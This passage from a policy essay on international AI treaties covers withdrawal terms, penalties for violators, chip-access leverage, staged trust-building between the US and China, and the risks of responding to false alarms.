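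The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to finish a large data centre, so that members could respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Losing the chips would remove most of the reward for leaving, but a government that wanted to race would have little reason to comply. The draft acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

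Britain has proposed a looser agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He hopes to reach a deal, called the Manchester Compact, during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

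The compact would rest mostly on reputation, because governments would hardly punish another for losing control of its AI systems by giving up control of their own. It would also be hard to tell when a government had broken so broad a promise. The reports and checks would encourage compliance more than the principle itself, because other governments could at least see whether a country had published the reports and admitted the assessors.

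### How to punish a violator

Guzman expects reputation to work well in treaties with many members, because all of them can lower their opinion of a violator. But Brewster objects that shutting a violator out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be self-defeating, and this objection applies to any treaty that needs wide participation. If a country missed its targets under a climate treaty, for example, offering it more aid or lighter duties might be better than excluding it.

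Expelling a country that violated an AI treaty would free it from inspections and limits, which is presumably what it wanted. Relaxing its obligations would be no better, since one dangerous project could defeat the purpose of the whole treaty. The other members would need to keep the violator bound by the treaty and deprive it of some other benefit.

Access to advanced chips is the most obvious benefit to withhold from a state that cheats. Under the MIRI draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while countries outside the treaty could not. If losing access to chips lowers the game's payoff for cheating without winning from 1 to −1, a state does better by cheating only if its chance of winning exceeds 0.34, up from 0.20. The penalty would not affect a state that cheated and won, so it cannot replace early detection.

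It would also hurt some countries much more than others. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. The United States has far more influence over both than China does. China could use its control of rare earths against the United States, but this would be a linkage penalty, and American manufacturers would find other suppliers in time.

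Scher and colleagues mention chips that would work only with regular approval from several countries, so that each could switch off the others'. This would make punishment quick and more equal, but it would also let a government shut down its rival's AI industry during a quarrel over Taiwan. Neither government is likely to accept that risk without a great deal of trust.

A treaty can also weaken reputation as a reason to comply by setting a penalty in advance. Brewster (2013), in *Pricing Compliance*, argues that formal remedies can turn a breach into an option that a state may take if it accepts the penalty. Other members may then still regard that state as cooperative. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period with 30% added, which looks more like interest on a loan than a punishment. Russia repeatedly broke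 the European Convention on Human Rights, paid the compensation the court ordered, and for years avoided expulsion from the Council of Europe.

An AI treaty might impose a $10 billion fine for an oversized training run. A government that expected the model to be worth far more would pay the fine, and could then say the matter was settled. Brewster concludes that negotiators may do better with no formal remedy than with one too weak to deter. Most of her examples concern trade and investment, and governments would probably be less forgiving of a country that broke a treaty to build a weapon. Even so, an AI treaty should avoid fixed penalties that a rich state could afford.

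The MIRI draft sets no fixed penalty, because the Council can keep adding demands until the violator complies. Ideally, the violator would also have to delete the forbidden model and so lose what it had gained. But a model is a set of files, and inspectors could never be sure that they had found every copy.

### Small steps and matched responses

Scher and colleagues suggest one way to reach their treaty in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then warn each other about major training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most important systems. The two countries would adopt limits only after testing ways to verify them.

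Small steps limit what either side can lose by trusting the other, but governments learn little from seeing an easy promise kept. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that the United States is reliable. If reliable states keep an easy promise 99% of the time and unreliable ones 95%, ten kept promises raise the estimate only to about 60%. One demanding promise, which reliable states would keep 90% of the time and unreliable ones 40%, raises it to 69% if kept. A government planning to cheat later would also have good reason to keep the easy promises first.

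The stages should therefore become demanding fairly soon. For example, each country could let the other's inspectors into one large data centre before either accepted a limit on training. The pace of AI progress is another reason to hurry, since a limit that looks safe when talks begin may be much too high by the time they end.

A matched response works best if a government can later undo it. A country could stop sharing data, turn inspectors away or hold back chips until the violator complied again. If it resumed training instead, it could not unlearn what it discovered. But milder responses did not bring Russia back to the CFE Treaty or New START, so a violator would need to expect stronger ones to follow. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could help restore trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections.

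Responding too quickly is also dangerous. If a serious violation happens in one year out of a hundred, and monitors catch 90% of violations but raise a false alarm in 5% of other years, only about 15% of alarms will be real. A government that resumed training after every alarm would probably end the treaty over a false one. Waiting the five days that the MIRI draft allows for an explanation would do little harm and could prevent this.

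Clear definitions would make both mistakes and excuses less likely. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a larger training run is as definite a breach as a 1,001st missile under a limit of 1,000, provided that inspectors can count the operations. A ban on research that would "materially advance" superintelligence leaves much more room for argument. Even the numerical limit needs careful wording, because a laboratory could divide one large training run into several smaller ones, much as Russia developed a prohibited missile through two kinds of test that each looked lawful. The negotiators would have to decide in advance when separate runs count as one.
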